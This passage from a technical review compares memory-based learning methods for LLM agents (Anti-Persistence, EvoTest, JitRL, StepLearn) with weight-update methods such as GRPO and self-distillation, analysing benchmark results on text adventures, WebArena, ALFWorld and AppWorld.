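Memory usually helped, and storing trajectories alone beat using no memory in all nine combinations. ExpeL, an earlier method that extracts rules from past attempts, did worse than no memory in three of them. The effect of stored rules can depend on the model. ExpeL's most severe drop was with Llama-4-Scout, which fell to 7.2%, but on the same tasks it raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's score by almost 18 points.

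False rules may not have caused the worst results. On the science tasks, Llama-4-Scout completed 7.2% with both rules and trajectories in memory, compared with 9.4% without memory. With both, it averaged 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 with trajectories alone, so most attempts must have ended almost immediately. The longer prompt may have made this model stop early. But with rules alone, it averaged 1.33 calls and completed 18.9%, so short attempts don't fully explain the failures.

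### Keeping records and discarding rules

The last row of the table shows Anti-Persistence, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose. It stores attempts and their outcomes but no rules. Before each task, the system chooses one of four ways to use these records. It can show the agent similar attempts directly, or it can have a model write patterns of action based on successes, an overall plan based on successes, or a list of mistakes to avoid based on failures. The agent reads this guidance during the task, and the system then deletes it.

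To choose, the system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each option μ the score

U(μ) = r(μ) + c √(ln N / n<sub>μ</sub>).

Here r(μ) is the average reward when the agent used option μ, weighted towards similar and recent tasks, minus a small deduction for the extra model call. N is the number of tasks looked up, n<sub>μ</sub> is how many of them used the option, and c is 0.5. The second term favours options with few trials.

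In a constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The list of mistakes averaged 0.85 success on two earlier tasks. Subtracting 0.20 for the model call and adding 0.54 for having few trials gives 1.19, the highest score. The model then reads three failures, including one in which the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, and writes that the agent must pick up an object before heating it. An average from two tasks is very noisy, but a poor choice gives the agent bad guidance for only one task.

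Anti-Persistence beat trajectory memory in all nine combinations, by 6.4 points on average, with about the same number of model calls per task (9.3 compared with 9.5). The most informative comparison changed only whether the system kept the guidance after use. Storing the guidance reduced Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, below its score with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost only 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 in the web shop.

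These results favour temporary rules, but they don't establish that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules. To test this directly, Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success, then checked the rules that a model later wrote from attempts that used them. In most of six settings, these later rules were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. However, a correct rule for difficult tasks would also be flagged, and the rules derived from it probably concern the same tasks. The team also didn't have the group sizes needed to judge the uncertainty.

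The direct effect of a false rule can be small. On 30 tasks in a simulated set of apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately false ones. Compared with having no rules, it completed about one task fewer with false rules and about five more with correct ones, so discarding every rule would lose gains of this kind.

Yet keeping only good rules was difficult. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules for the web shop, ordinary rule memory improved from 38.7% to 46.0%, but permanently adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. Anti-Persistence is also sensitive to its settings. With Qwen3-Coder-Next in the web shop, it scored 54.0% when older outcomes slowly lost weight and 48.7% when they didn't, which is below the 50.7% for plain trajectory memory. Temporary guidance also affects the attempt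 that is stored, so the loop can continue through the trajectories.

### Old and new memories in conflict

A record can also mislead because it is out of date. In the database task of Asawa and colleagues, a migration renames tables halfway through. By then, an agent may have many records with the old names, and at first it has only one or two with the new ones.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, tested this kind of imbalance in 50 travel-planning cases. In each case, a valid update had replaced an earlier preference, and the agent could retrieve three memories. It adopted the update 84% of the time. The team then added eight memories of one kind and tried two ways of searching memory, by matching words and by comparing numerical representations of meaning (embeddings):

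| Eight added memories | Word search: update retrieved | Word search: update adopted | Embedding search: update retrieved | Embedding search: update adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100% | 84% | 92% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 100% | 82% | 82% | 66% |
| Repeated history | 66% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Conflicting values for the same preference | 34% | 34% | 54% | 40% |

The number of memories mattered less than how they related to the update. With word search, conflicting values pushed the update out of the top three results in two-thirds of cases, but the agent adopted it whenever it was retrieved. Better retrieval would fix that failure. Repeated history interfered with both retrieving the update and following it. The agent retrieved the update 66% of the time and followed it in only 76% of those cases. An agent faces a similar problem when it records a correction after many repetitions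 of a habit that worked by luck.

The size of the effect depends on the data. As old values accumulated in four other datasets, adoption of updates fell by 72 to 94 points with word search but by only 4 to 12 points with embedding search. Ding and colleagues also trained a small model to choose how to mix the two searches. Adding conflict cases to its training raised success on conflicting updates by 11 to 61 points. But the system usually still retrieved the outdated memories, and the team trained a separate model for each dataset.

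Wording also affects whether the agent accepts an invalid memory. When the memory appeared as a recent passing mention, the agent accepted it at most 2% of the time. When the same content appeared as an authoritative correction, the acceptance rate was 26% with word search and 14% with embedding search. Reflections are usually written as firm advice, so a mistaken reflection may well have more influence than the raw attempt it came from.

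### Rules that help one kind of task and hurt another

Even a correct rule does harm if the agent applies it too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Coder-Next on repairing small programs with nine families of bugs, such as errors at the boundary of a range or in the ordering of a list. The agent learned through a written rule of at most 360 characters. Before accepting a new rule, a gate compared it with the old one on test programs from the current family and all earlier ones.

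In eight runs that began with boundary errors, the gate accepted a rule such as counting the values where low ≤ x ≤ high. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule raised the score on boundary tasks by 0.398 but lowered it by 0.461 on one other task family and by 0.234 on another. The gate couldn't detect these losses because the agent hadn't encountered those families yet. It then rejected every later proposal, so the agent kept using the boundary rule for all 12 rounds.

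Cheng and colleagues recalculated the results as if the agent had used the rule only on boundary tasks. The average score over the run rose from 0.713 to 0.816, compared with 0.775 for an agent that never updated its memory. All eight rules had passed hidden tests on their own task family, but six lowered the overall score when the agent used them on every task. Shared weights have the same weakness, but a written rule is easier to confine to the tasks it was written for.

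In 27 further runs with the families in random order, the best gate depended on whether the agent kept separate rules:

| Rules the system accepts | One rule for all families | A separate rule for each family |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Those that pass the strict gate | 0.785 | 0.848 |
| Those that do better on visible tests | 0.744 | 0.884 |
| Every well-formed rule | 0.696 | 0.871 |

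Looser gates accepted more harmful changes when there was one shared rule, but when each family had its own rule, they accepted more useful rules and each mistake affected only its own family. The strict gate accepted 63 separate rules, none of which lowered the next overall score. The gate based on visible tests accepted 287, of which 11 lowered it.

Separate rules depend on recognising each task's family. The system in the table was given the family, and when it had to predict the family instead, its score with the strict gate fell from 0.848 to 0.810. On a final set of tasks, using a rule from the wrong family scored 0.686, below the 0.764 for the original instructions. The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B already scored 0.909 without updates, and neither shared nor separate rules made a clear difference.

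### Lessons that change from run to run

A playbook that a model keeps rewriting depends on which attempts the model reads first, because each rewrite starts from the previous version. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tests this with an analyser that kept up to 1,500 words of lessons about reviewing conversations and revised them as it worked through a set of database problems. The score averaged 28.0% across four orders of the same problems, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, compared with 36.0% without lessons.

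But the order may not be the cause, because the scores varied about as much when the lessons were relearned several times in one fixed order. Chance differences in how the model writes the lessons could account for all the variation. In a single earlier run with a different model, lessons had raised the database score from 32% to 44%, so one run of such a method can easily be misleading.

### What an operator can repair

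Memory is easier to correct than weights because an operator can read an entry and may see at once what is wrong with it. How much a correction achieves depends on the fault. If a rule harms other task families, the operator can restrict it to its own family instead of deleting it. To correct an outdated preference, the operator has to find every repetition of it, including paraphrases. A playbook that has gone wrong over many rewrites is harder to correct line by line, but the system can write a new one from the original attempts if it has kept them.

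Copied errors and faulty rules are the hardest to remove, because deleting them leaves behind the later records derived from them. The system can trace those records if it logs which entries the agent read during each attempt, but the list can be too long to be useful. Suppose memory holds 100 records, one of them bad, and the agent reads four random records before each new attempt and stores the result. By the time memory holds 1,000 records, more than half will on average trace back to the bad one. Most of them probably didn't inherit the error, so deleting them all would throw away a lot of sound experience.

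*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that the 435 works it reviewed focus more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it. Without a record of which entries came from which, an operator can still restore a copy of memory from before the bad entry. Like restoring a checkpoint of the weights, this also discards everything useful the agent has learned since.

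## Comparisons on repeated attempts at the same tasks

The simplest way to compare weight updates with memory is to give an agent the same task many times and see how quickly it improves. Three studies did this, and in their main results, agents with frozen weights and some form of memory beat agents with trained weights. But in most of these comparisons, the agents also differed in language model, amount of experience or scoring method.

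### Fifty playthroughs of six text adventures

In the EvoTest experiments of He and colleagues, an agent played each of six text adventure games 50 times, with at most 110 commands per playthrough. Its score is the average over all 50 playthroughs, as a share of the maximum. A method that learns slowly therefore scores low even if it ends up playing well.

EvoTest uses two models. One plays a game, and between playthroughs the other reads the whole transcript and proposes new configurations for the player. A configuration has four parts: the instructions in the prompt, a store of commands that earned points, settings such as how random the player's choices are, and small routines that summarise progress and consult the store. By the 49th playthrough of the game Detective, the instructions were an exact list of commands for scoring 330 of 360 points.

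| Method | What changes between playthroughs | Playing model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 |
| Raw memory | Full transcripts in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.13 |
| Online supervised training | Weights | Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| Online GRPO | Weights | Qwen3-32B | 0.30 |
| Reflexion | Written reflections in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.32 |
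| EvoPrompt | Instructions in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 |
| EvoTest | Whole configuration | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 |

Over five random seeds, EvoTest averaged 0.48 (standard deviation 0.01) and GRPO averaged 0.31 (standard deviation 0.03), a gap too large to be explained by luck between runs. But not every memory method in the table outscored every training method. Reading raw transcripts barely helped the agent, and GRPO scored more than twice as high.

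### Different models behind the scores

The main text of the EvoTest paper states that all methods used the same models, but according to an appendix, the two training methods used Qwen3-32B, an open model, while the others used Gemini. The paper gives no score for Qwen3-32B without training, so the table doesn't show how much GRPO improved the model.

They then ran EvoTest with Qwen3-32B as the player on three of the games:

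| Method | Detective | Zork1 | Balances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online supervised training, Qwen plays | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Online GRPO, Qwen plays | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| EvoTest, Qwen plays | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| EvoTest, Gemini plays | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Using the same player reduces EvoTest's lead over GRPO on these games from 0.16 to 0.10, and most of what remains comes from Detective.

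Even this comparison is unequal, because EvoTest still used OpenAI's o3 to read the transcripts and write the new configurations. In a separate test with Gemini as the player, replacing o3 with Qwen3-32B lowered the average on the same three games from 0.47 to 0.39. If the replacement lowered the average by as much with Qwen as the player, a version of EvoTest that used only Qwen would score about 0.33, barely above GRPO's 0.31. This is a rough estimate, since He and colleagues didn't run that version.

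An advantage of learning through text is that a stronger model can help. GRPO learns only from the score, whereas o3 can read that a door was locked and work out that the player needs a key. But this means some of EvoTest's gain may come from o3's abilities rather than from keeping the player's weights frozen.

### A lucky score misleads a frozen agent

The clearest case of overfitting in the EvoTest experiments involves an agent with frozen weights. Before each playthrough, the system has to choose between the current configuration and new variants of it. Like Anti-Persistence, it adds a bonus for rarely tried options to the average result, which gives each configuration the score

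average result + β √(ln N / (1 + n)),

where N is the total number of playthroughs so far, n is how many of them used that configuration, and β sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose an established configuration has averaged 0.60 over nine playthroughs, and a new variant gets 0.80 by luck on its first. With β at 0.1, the rule gives the variant 0.91 and the established configuration 0.65, so it picks the variant again. If the variant now gets 0.20, its average drops to 0.50 and its score to 0.59, and the system goes back to the established configuration. (The published rule lists only the configuration just played and its new variants as candidates, so the system would have to keep older ones available for this to work.)

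When He and colleagues replaced this rule with greedy selection, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.68 on Detective, from 0.14 to 0.08 on Zork1 and from 0.32 to 0.22 on Balances. The agent's results became unstable, with sudden drops that the researchers attribute to the system committing to a variant that had scored well once by luck. On all three games, only removing instruction rewriting lowered the score more. Removing the store of successful commands, for example, lowered the Detective score only to 0.82.

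### JitRL on websites

JitRL, which adjusts a frozen model's choices using the average results of similar past actions, had its main test on WebArena. This benchmark sets tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. Li and colleagues gave the agent five attempts at each task, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model:

| Method | Average over five attempts | Fifth attempt |
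|---|---|---|
| No learning | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| EvoTest | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| Reflexion | 41.1% | 42.1% |
| Raw memory | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| JitRL | 47.0% | 51.4% |

JitRL's gain didn't come only from memorised solutions, since it still beat the agent without learning on all five websites when it could retrieve records only from other tasks. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points on the code-hosting site to 18.6 on the forum.

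The comparison with trained agents used WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of 165 tasks. JitRL succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 46.1% for WebRL, a reinforcement-learning method that generates new training tasks from the agent's failures, and 23.0% for supervised training on about 1,000 human demonstrations. Both trained agents were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 trained before the test, while JitRL used Gemini. JitRL's figure is also for its fifth attempt at each task, so unlike the trained agents, it had already practised on the test.

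In an appendix, Li and colleagues compare the methods on the same models, with conflicting results:

| Shared model | Experience before scoring | JitRL | WebRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Training on other WebArena tasks | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Earlier attempts at the test tasks | 33.0% | 27.3% |

Weight updates did better than JitRL when plenty of experience was available in advance. Both methods did much better than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, which solved 12.7% of the tasks. JitRL did better when there were only a few attempts at each task, which Li and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning needing far more data.

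The second result is weak evidence by itself. With 165 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 5 points, nearly as large as the 5.7-point gap. The two agents also appear not to have been tested on exactly the same tasks, since JitRL's 52.63% on the forum fits 10 successes in 19 tasks, but no number of successes out of 19 gives WebRL's 50%.

### Overfitting or slow learning

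He et al. argue that a single playthrough is too noisy for a useful gradient step. In one example from Detective, the agent keeps trying to go west where the game doesn't allow it. The command earns 0 points, but so does unlocking a door, which may be essential. The reward alone doesn't distinguish the two, and a single update based on it is "insufficient" to correct the agent.

That describes an agent that learns too little, not one that learns the wrong lesson. Another example from He and colleagues doesn't fit the argument. In a game called Library, EvoTest discovered that asking a technician about the security gates makes him leave. They present this as a step that earns no immediate points and that reinforcement learning would struggle to find, but the agent recorded 2 points for it in its notes.

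If the trained agent had overfitted, it should have repeated accidental actions after lucky playthroughs, and its later scores might have fallen below those of the untrained model. Readers can't check for such a fall without a score for untrained Qwen3-32B. The appendix also specifies one GRPO update after each playthrough but gives no group size. Since standard GRPO gets no training signal from a group of one, the method must have used extra playthroughs or a different calculation.

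The supervised baseline has two incompatible descriptions. In one, the model imitates everything it did in the last playthrough, including its mistakes. In the other, it imitates only the commands that raised the score, so a bad playthrough gives it almost nothing to learn from. Its score of 0.23 could therefore reflect reinforced mistakes if the first description is right, or mainly slow learning if the second is.

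Better evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on Zork1 under different settings. Each run had 50 updates, and the model played one scored game after each:

| Playthroughs per update | Passes over each batch | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 millionth | 16.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 millionth | 13.6 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 millionth | 12.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 millionth | 10.4 |
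| 8 | 4 | 1 millionth | 17.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 millionths | 25.5 |
| 64 | 1 | 10 millionths | 40.7 |

At the low learning rate, averaging over four times as many playthroughs lowered the score slightly, though it should have helped if noise had been the main obstacle. With four passes over each batch, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the score from 17.1 to 25.5. These results suggest that the original agent was mostly learning too slowly.

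Noise may matter more at the higher rate, since the best run also used eight times as many playthroughs per update. But that run made only one pass over each batch, and no run combined 8 playthroughs, one pass and the higher rate, so the table can't separate the effects. Li and colleagues also report only one run per setting, and individual game scores in the first run ranged from 0 to 35.

They compare the best GRPO run with an average of 53.0 for JitRL and state that both used Qwen3-32B, but elsewhere in the paper 53.0 is JitRL's score with Gemini. With Qwen3-32B, JitRL averaged 42.1, only 1.4 points more than GRPO, whose score levelled off near 55 in the last 20 updates. So a well-tuned GRPO agent can play this game about as well as JitRL on average.

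GRPO needs far more practice, though. JitRL played 50 games, while the best GRPO run trained on 3,200. After 50 games, GRPO would still have been collecting its first batch of 64. On the other two games, Library and Zork3, the Qwen3-32B results compare JitRL only with untuned GRPO. JitRL scored 20.8 on Library and 2.3 on Zork3, while GRPO scored 13.6 and 1.1.

### StepLearn and models trained beforehand

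Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched models by using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for every agent in one set of tests. StepLearn, which tests its lessons before reusing them in later attempts, went through 155 of the WebArena-Lite tasks and 134 household tasks from ALFWorld five times each:

| Method | WebArena-Lite | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| Supervised training | 32.9% | 58.5% |
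| Majority-vote training | 37.9% | 73.5% |
| Raw memory | 43.2% | 76.4% |
| EvoTest | 55.6% | 83.9% |
| StepLearn | 57.8% | 88.1% |

The trained agents learned before the test, and their weights were frozen during it. On ALFWorld, the majority-vote model made two attempts at each task and succeeded in 197 of 268 attempts, while StepLearn made five attempts at each task and learned throughout. This difference could favour StepLearn, which could improve on tasks it had already seen. It could also favour the trained agents, because their scores include only attempts made after training, while StepLearn's average includes its earliest attempts.

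The trained agents also learned from different material. On WebArena-Lite, the supervised model imitated 9,415 examples from an outside dataset, so its score doesn't measure learning from its own attempts. The majority-vote agent made eight attempts at each task. A filter removed unsuitable attempts using the environment's verdict on success, and the agent imitated remaining attempts that matched the most common answer. It was never penalized for failures, so the result isn't evidence about GRPO. Each update was kept only if it passed a test on nine fixed tasks. All 20 updates passed, but each task was worth 11 percentage points, so the test could detect only severe damage.

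StepLearn's success rate on ALFWorld changed little with repetition. It was 86.6% in the first round and stayed between that and 89.6%. Lessons from earlier tasks and from earlier in the same attempt could explain some of the high first-round score. But the agent also had a scratchpad and instructions on how to find, take and place objects, and the published settings don't state whether the agent without learning had them too. Switching off individual parts of StepLearn's learning lowered its score by at most 3.9 points. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the scratchpad and instructions with all the learning switched off, so the 21.7-point lead over the agent without learning may not all come from learning.

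The websites provide better evidence of improvement with practice. StepLearn gained 7.1 points between the first round and the fifth, rising from 54.8% to 61.9%, while EvoTest gained 0.6 points.

### An agent trained on its own failures

The supervised model scored 58.5% on ALFWorld, below the 66.4% of the model it started from. It was trained on that model's first-round attempts, both successes and failures. One might expect a drop if it learned to repeat the mistakes in those attempts.

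However, the two models may not have been tested in the same settings. The fine-tuned model had two worked examples in its prompt and a particular configuration for listing valid actions. Zhao and colleagues don't state whether the untrained model had either. Reflexion, the one ALFWorld baseline they describe in detail, had no worked examples. If the untrained model also had none, the true harm from training was greater than 7.9 points if such examples improve performance, and smaller if they distract the model.

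Even with matching settings, the comparison wouldn't show that the failures caused the drop. Training changed all of the model's weights using roughly one attempt per task, which could have damaged the model even if every attempt had succeeded. Training a second model only on the successes would separate these explanations.

The majority-vote agent started from this weakened model and reached 73.5%, 15 points above that model and 7 above the untrained one. The weights could therefore still improve when the agent used a majority vote to choose what to learn from.

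### Time and cost per update

On the text adventures, each weight update took 5 to 10 minutes, which adds up to between 4 and 8 hours over 50 playthroughs. Each EvoTest update took 20 to 30 seconds, or 17 to 25 minutes in total.

Li and colleagues report a much larger difference in cost: about $9,900 for WebRL and $290 for JitRL. Most of the $290 was for running the agent, since the same test without learning cost $200. The WebRL figure covers 154 hours of training on 16 H200 processors and excludes the cost of running the test tasks. It is also a one-off expense that an operator could spread over many tasks.

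In the StepLearn study, training was much cheaper:

| Method | WebArena-Lite | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | $59.60 | $24.40 |
| Majority-vote training | $76.00 | $108.00 |
| No learning | $23.80 | $43.60 |
| Raw memory | $32.80 | $188.80 |
| JitRL | $71.40 | $196.40 |
| StepLearn | $31.10 | $48.60 |

The first two rows give the cost of training Qwen, again excluding the test itself. The others give the cost of running GPT-5-mini, which Zhao and colleagues used in a second set of tests. StepLearn added only $5 to $7 to the cost of an agent that doesn't learn. But memory is not always cheaper than training. On ALFWorld, rereading raw transcripts added $145, more than majority-vote training cost.

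### 25,600 attempts at one problem

Weight updates can work very well on a single problem when attempts are plentiful and the score is precise. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, separately on each of several scientific and engineering problems. Each run used 50 updates, with 512 attempts per update, and cost about $500. On one task, the model wrote a program for an H100 processor that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. On an A100, the model's time was 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. The method, TTT-Discover, also improved the best known bound on a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős.

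The training deliberately concentrates on the best attempts. Apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model, an attempt with reward R has the advantage

e<sup>βR</sup> / mean(e<sup>βR</sup>) − 1,

where the mean is over attempts from the same starting point. Suppose four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. GRPO would give positive advantages to the last two. With β at 5, only the best attempt has a positive advantage, 2.32, and the one that scored 0.6 gets −0.55 even though it is above average.

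An agent that had to perform well on every new attempt could learn bad habits this way. Here a lucky attempt is useful because the system saves the solution itself, such as a fast program, and the model never has to write it again. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't need the trained model to perform well on average or on other problems, so their results don't show whether it would.

TTT-Discover also keeps a memory of earlier solutions and starts new attempts from promising ones, so its success is evidence for combining weight updates with memory. *ThetaEvolve* combines them too, and it improved the best-known bounds on two open problems, including one about packing circles, using a model of only 8 billion parameters.

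Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, which searches for solutions with a frozen model, for the same 25,600 attempts. Its prompts grew so long that many replies hit the length limit before the model had finished. A memory method with shorter prompts might have been a stronger baseline.

### What the comparisons can establish

In each of the three agent studies, the study's own method scored highest, and the rankings of the other methods conflict. Li and colleagues found that JitRL beat EvoTest by 7.7 points on WebArena, while Zhao and colleagues found that EvoTest beat JitRL by 11 to 18 points in all four combinations of model and benchmark. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with GPT-5-mini on websites, JitRL scored 43.9%, below the 46.5% for the agent without learning. If the order of two memory methods depends this much on who runs them, a gap of 5 or 10 points between memory and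 weight updates is weak evidence that one approach is better.

The difference in how much practice the two methods need is more convincing. On Zork1, with the same model, JitRL took 50 games to reach an average score that GRPO took 3,200 games to match. An operator who can run a few dozen attempts at a recurring task therefore has good reason to try memory first.

None of this shows that weight updates are more likely to overfit than memory. To test that, researchers could take a trajectory that succeeded by luck, train one copy of a model on it, and store it in the memory of another copy. They could then count how often each copy repeats the accidental action, both in the original game and in one where the key is in a different room.

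## Comparisons on streams of related tasks

When an agent works through a stream of different tasks rather than replaying one game, a lesson helps only if it also holds for later tasks. Two studies from 2026 compared weight updates with memory on such streams, each using the same model for both methods, and reached opposite conclusions. Mirtaheri and colleagues got most of their improvement by putting past attempts in the prompt. Fallah and colleagues found that memory in the prompt did slightly worse than no learning, while the best weight updates nearly tripled the agent's success rate.

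### Memory and weights on the same four streams

Mirtaheri and colleagues used 109 tasks from four environments: 22 xarray issues, 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld (a simulated set of apps), 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, and 44 faulty database queries to repair. Qwen3.5-9B worked through each stream in five orders, under the score-then-update protocol with 16 scored attempts per task.

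The memory held complete past attempts with the grader's feedback, and the agent read all of them before each task. One version stored the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed, and another stored at most one success per task. When the space was full, the system either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones. The team tested these four kinds of memory, and no memory, with frozen weights, with GRPO, and with a self-distillation method called SDPO. The table shows the best memory, which stored only successes and stopped when full:

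| What the agent changes | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, with SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, with GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Memory | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Memory and weights, with SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
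| Memory and weights, with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Each of the four kinds of memory had a higher average than GRPO alone. On xarray, one memory stored the best attempt from each round until it was full. It held attempts from only about three earlier issues but raised success from 13.4% to 35.6%.

On the database tasks, GRPO matched the best memory method. That stream is twice as long as the others, so GRPO had 1,408 attempts to learn from by the end. When memory stored the best attempt from each round, it had room for at most about 19 of the 43 earlier tasks. Either the longer stream or the memory limit could explain the tie, and the team didn't test them separately.

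Adding GRPO raised the average for all four kinds of memory, by between 1.1 and 6.3 percentage points. For the best memory, the gain was 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.3, and the combined agent did slightly worse in one of the five orders. On two further streams, each tested in only one order, adding GRPO to this memory gained 6.4 points on 32 issues in the scikit-learn library and 4.3 points on 64 tasks with a toxicology database. The combination therefore probably helps, but most of the improvement over the frozen agent comes from memory.

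### Storing failed attempts

Whether failures belong in memory depended on the environment:

| Memory, with frozen weights | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attempt of each round, drops oldest | 39.4% | 66.9% | 50.3% | 28.5% |
| Successes only, drops oldest | 35.1% | 77.9% | 46.1% | 32.6% |
| Best attempt of each round, stops when full | 35.6% | 62.6% | 48.0% | 27.9% |
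| Successes only, stops when full | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% |

On AppWorld, allowing failures into memory lowered scores by 11 to 16 points. In one task order, the agent whose memory stopped adding entries when full scored 46.4%, below the 57.4% of the agent without memory. On the database tasks, allowing failures removed all the benefit of memory.

On xarray, storing failed attempts seems to have helped a little. The untrained agent rarely solves these issues, so there are few successes to store, and a failed attempt can still show where the code is and how to run the tests. However, storing failures isn't the only difference between the two versions. The one that stores them also keeps two attempts per task instead of one, so it fills up sooner and covers fewer tasks.

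GRPO helped most with the memory that allowed failures and stopped adding entries when full, which had the lowest average of the memories without GRPO. The gain was 6.3 points, and success rose in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. This memory never drops an early failure, so the agent reads that failure before every later task. GRPO can partly compensate by making actions copied from the failure less likely when they lead to low rewards.

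### Skipped checks

Memory made attempts shorter, partly because the agent no longer had to search for things it had already seen. On AppWorld, it almost stopped looking up how the apps' commands work. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted its answer without running any queries. On the last task in one ordering, none of its 16 attempts included a query, while all 16 of the frozen agent's did. Knowing the table names makes some queries unnecessary, but the agent can also use queries to test a new answer. With memory, the agent submitted both more correct answers and more wrong ones on this stream.

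When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, querying dropped at first, then recovered to near the frozen agent's level. On xarray, the agent more often ran the same test before and after an edit, and on AppWorld it more often read the data back after changing it. It still made few of the lookups that memory had made unnecessary.

A simplified example shows how GRPO can do this. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts with the same memory. In eight it runs a query first, and six of those succeed. In the other eight it submits immediately, and four succeed. The average reward is 0.625, so attempts with a query have an average advantage of +0.125 and those without have −0.125, and training favours running a query. Memory involves no such comparison, so if it stores one of the ten successes at random, there is a 40% chance of storing one without a query, which the agent may then copy.

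In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In its first attempt with memory alone, it asked each of three roommates for $31.25 and submitted. With both memory and GRPO, it calculated the correct share of $29.75, sent the requests and read them back before submitting. The agent with both passed all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for memory alone. But the agent with both read the data back in only 44% of its attempts, so this check can't explain the whole difference.

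Some checks don't help. In a database task about counting orders, the combined agent ran a query in every attempt and passed twice, while the agent with memory and SDPO never ran one and passed six times. In the combined agent's first attempt, the query returned a total of 9, which didn't show that the agent was mishandling orders with identical timestamps. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that their measurements don't establish that the restored checks caused the gains, and they suggest testing this by forcing or preventing the checks.

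### How self-distillation works

SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) is a method from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It uses the same model as a student and a teacher. The student makes an attempt. The teacher then reads the task together with feedback or a successful attempt, and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student could have written. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The advantage of a possible token v is

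A(v) = log [π(v | task, feedback) / π(v | task)],

where both probabilities also depend on what the student has written so far.

Suppose the agent holding the bar of soap has a 60% chance of putting it back, a 30% chance of carrying it to the garbage can and a 10% chance of doing something else. Given feedback that the soap never reached the garbage can, the teacher assigns these options probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. Their advantages are −1.10, +0.85 and 0. SDPO can therefore correct this one step without penalising the rest of the attempt. It can also learn from a task on which every attempt fails, as long as the feedback is informative.

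On 131 competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO, probably because a weak model makes poor use of the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues note that SDPO's advantages are biased but should have lower variance than GRPO's. The method is therefore less affected by chance, but more attempts won't correct a consistent error in the teacher's interpretation of feedback.

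The student's attempt can also mislead the teacher that is supposed to correct it. When Hübotter and colleagues included the attempt in the teacher's prompt, the teacher's solutions produced the same output as the student's in 30% of cases, up from 10%. Accuracy after training fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

### Why self-distillation failed on AppWorld

SDPO reduced the AppWorld score from 57.7% to 44.8%, and the score fell in all five task orders. The agent submitted more wrong answers. SDPO caused this drop with only three training steps per task, while GRPO used eight.

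One possible cause is that the teacher has information the student lacks. If the teacher has read a successful attempt, it may already know which folder holds the photos, and it will favour acting without looking. A student trained to match it may learn to skip the search even though it doesn't know where the photos are. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest this explanation for the database tasks, where SDPO did reduce querying. On AppWorld, however, the agent looked up the apps' commands about as often as before. It may have skipped other kinds of search, but the measurements don't show this.

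The choice of example could also matter. For each attempt, SDPO gives the teacher at most one other successful attempt from the same round, chosen by its position in the batch. The same success may guide the updates for up to 15 other attempts, and if it contains a lucky guess or a pointless step, the teacher may favour it in all of them. GRPO instead compares the results of all 16 attempts. The team didn't vary how SDPO chooses its examples, so this explanation is untested.

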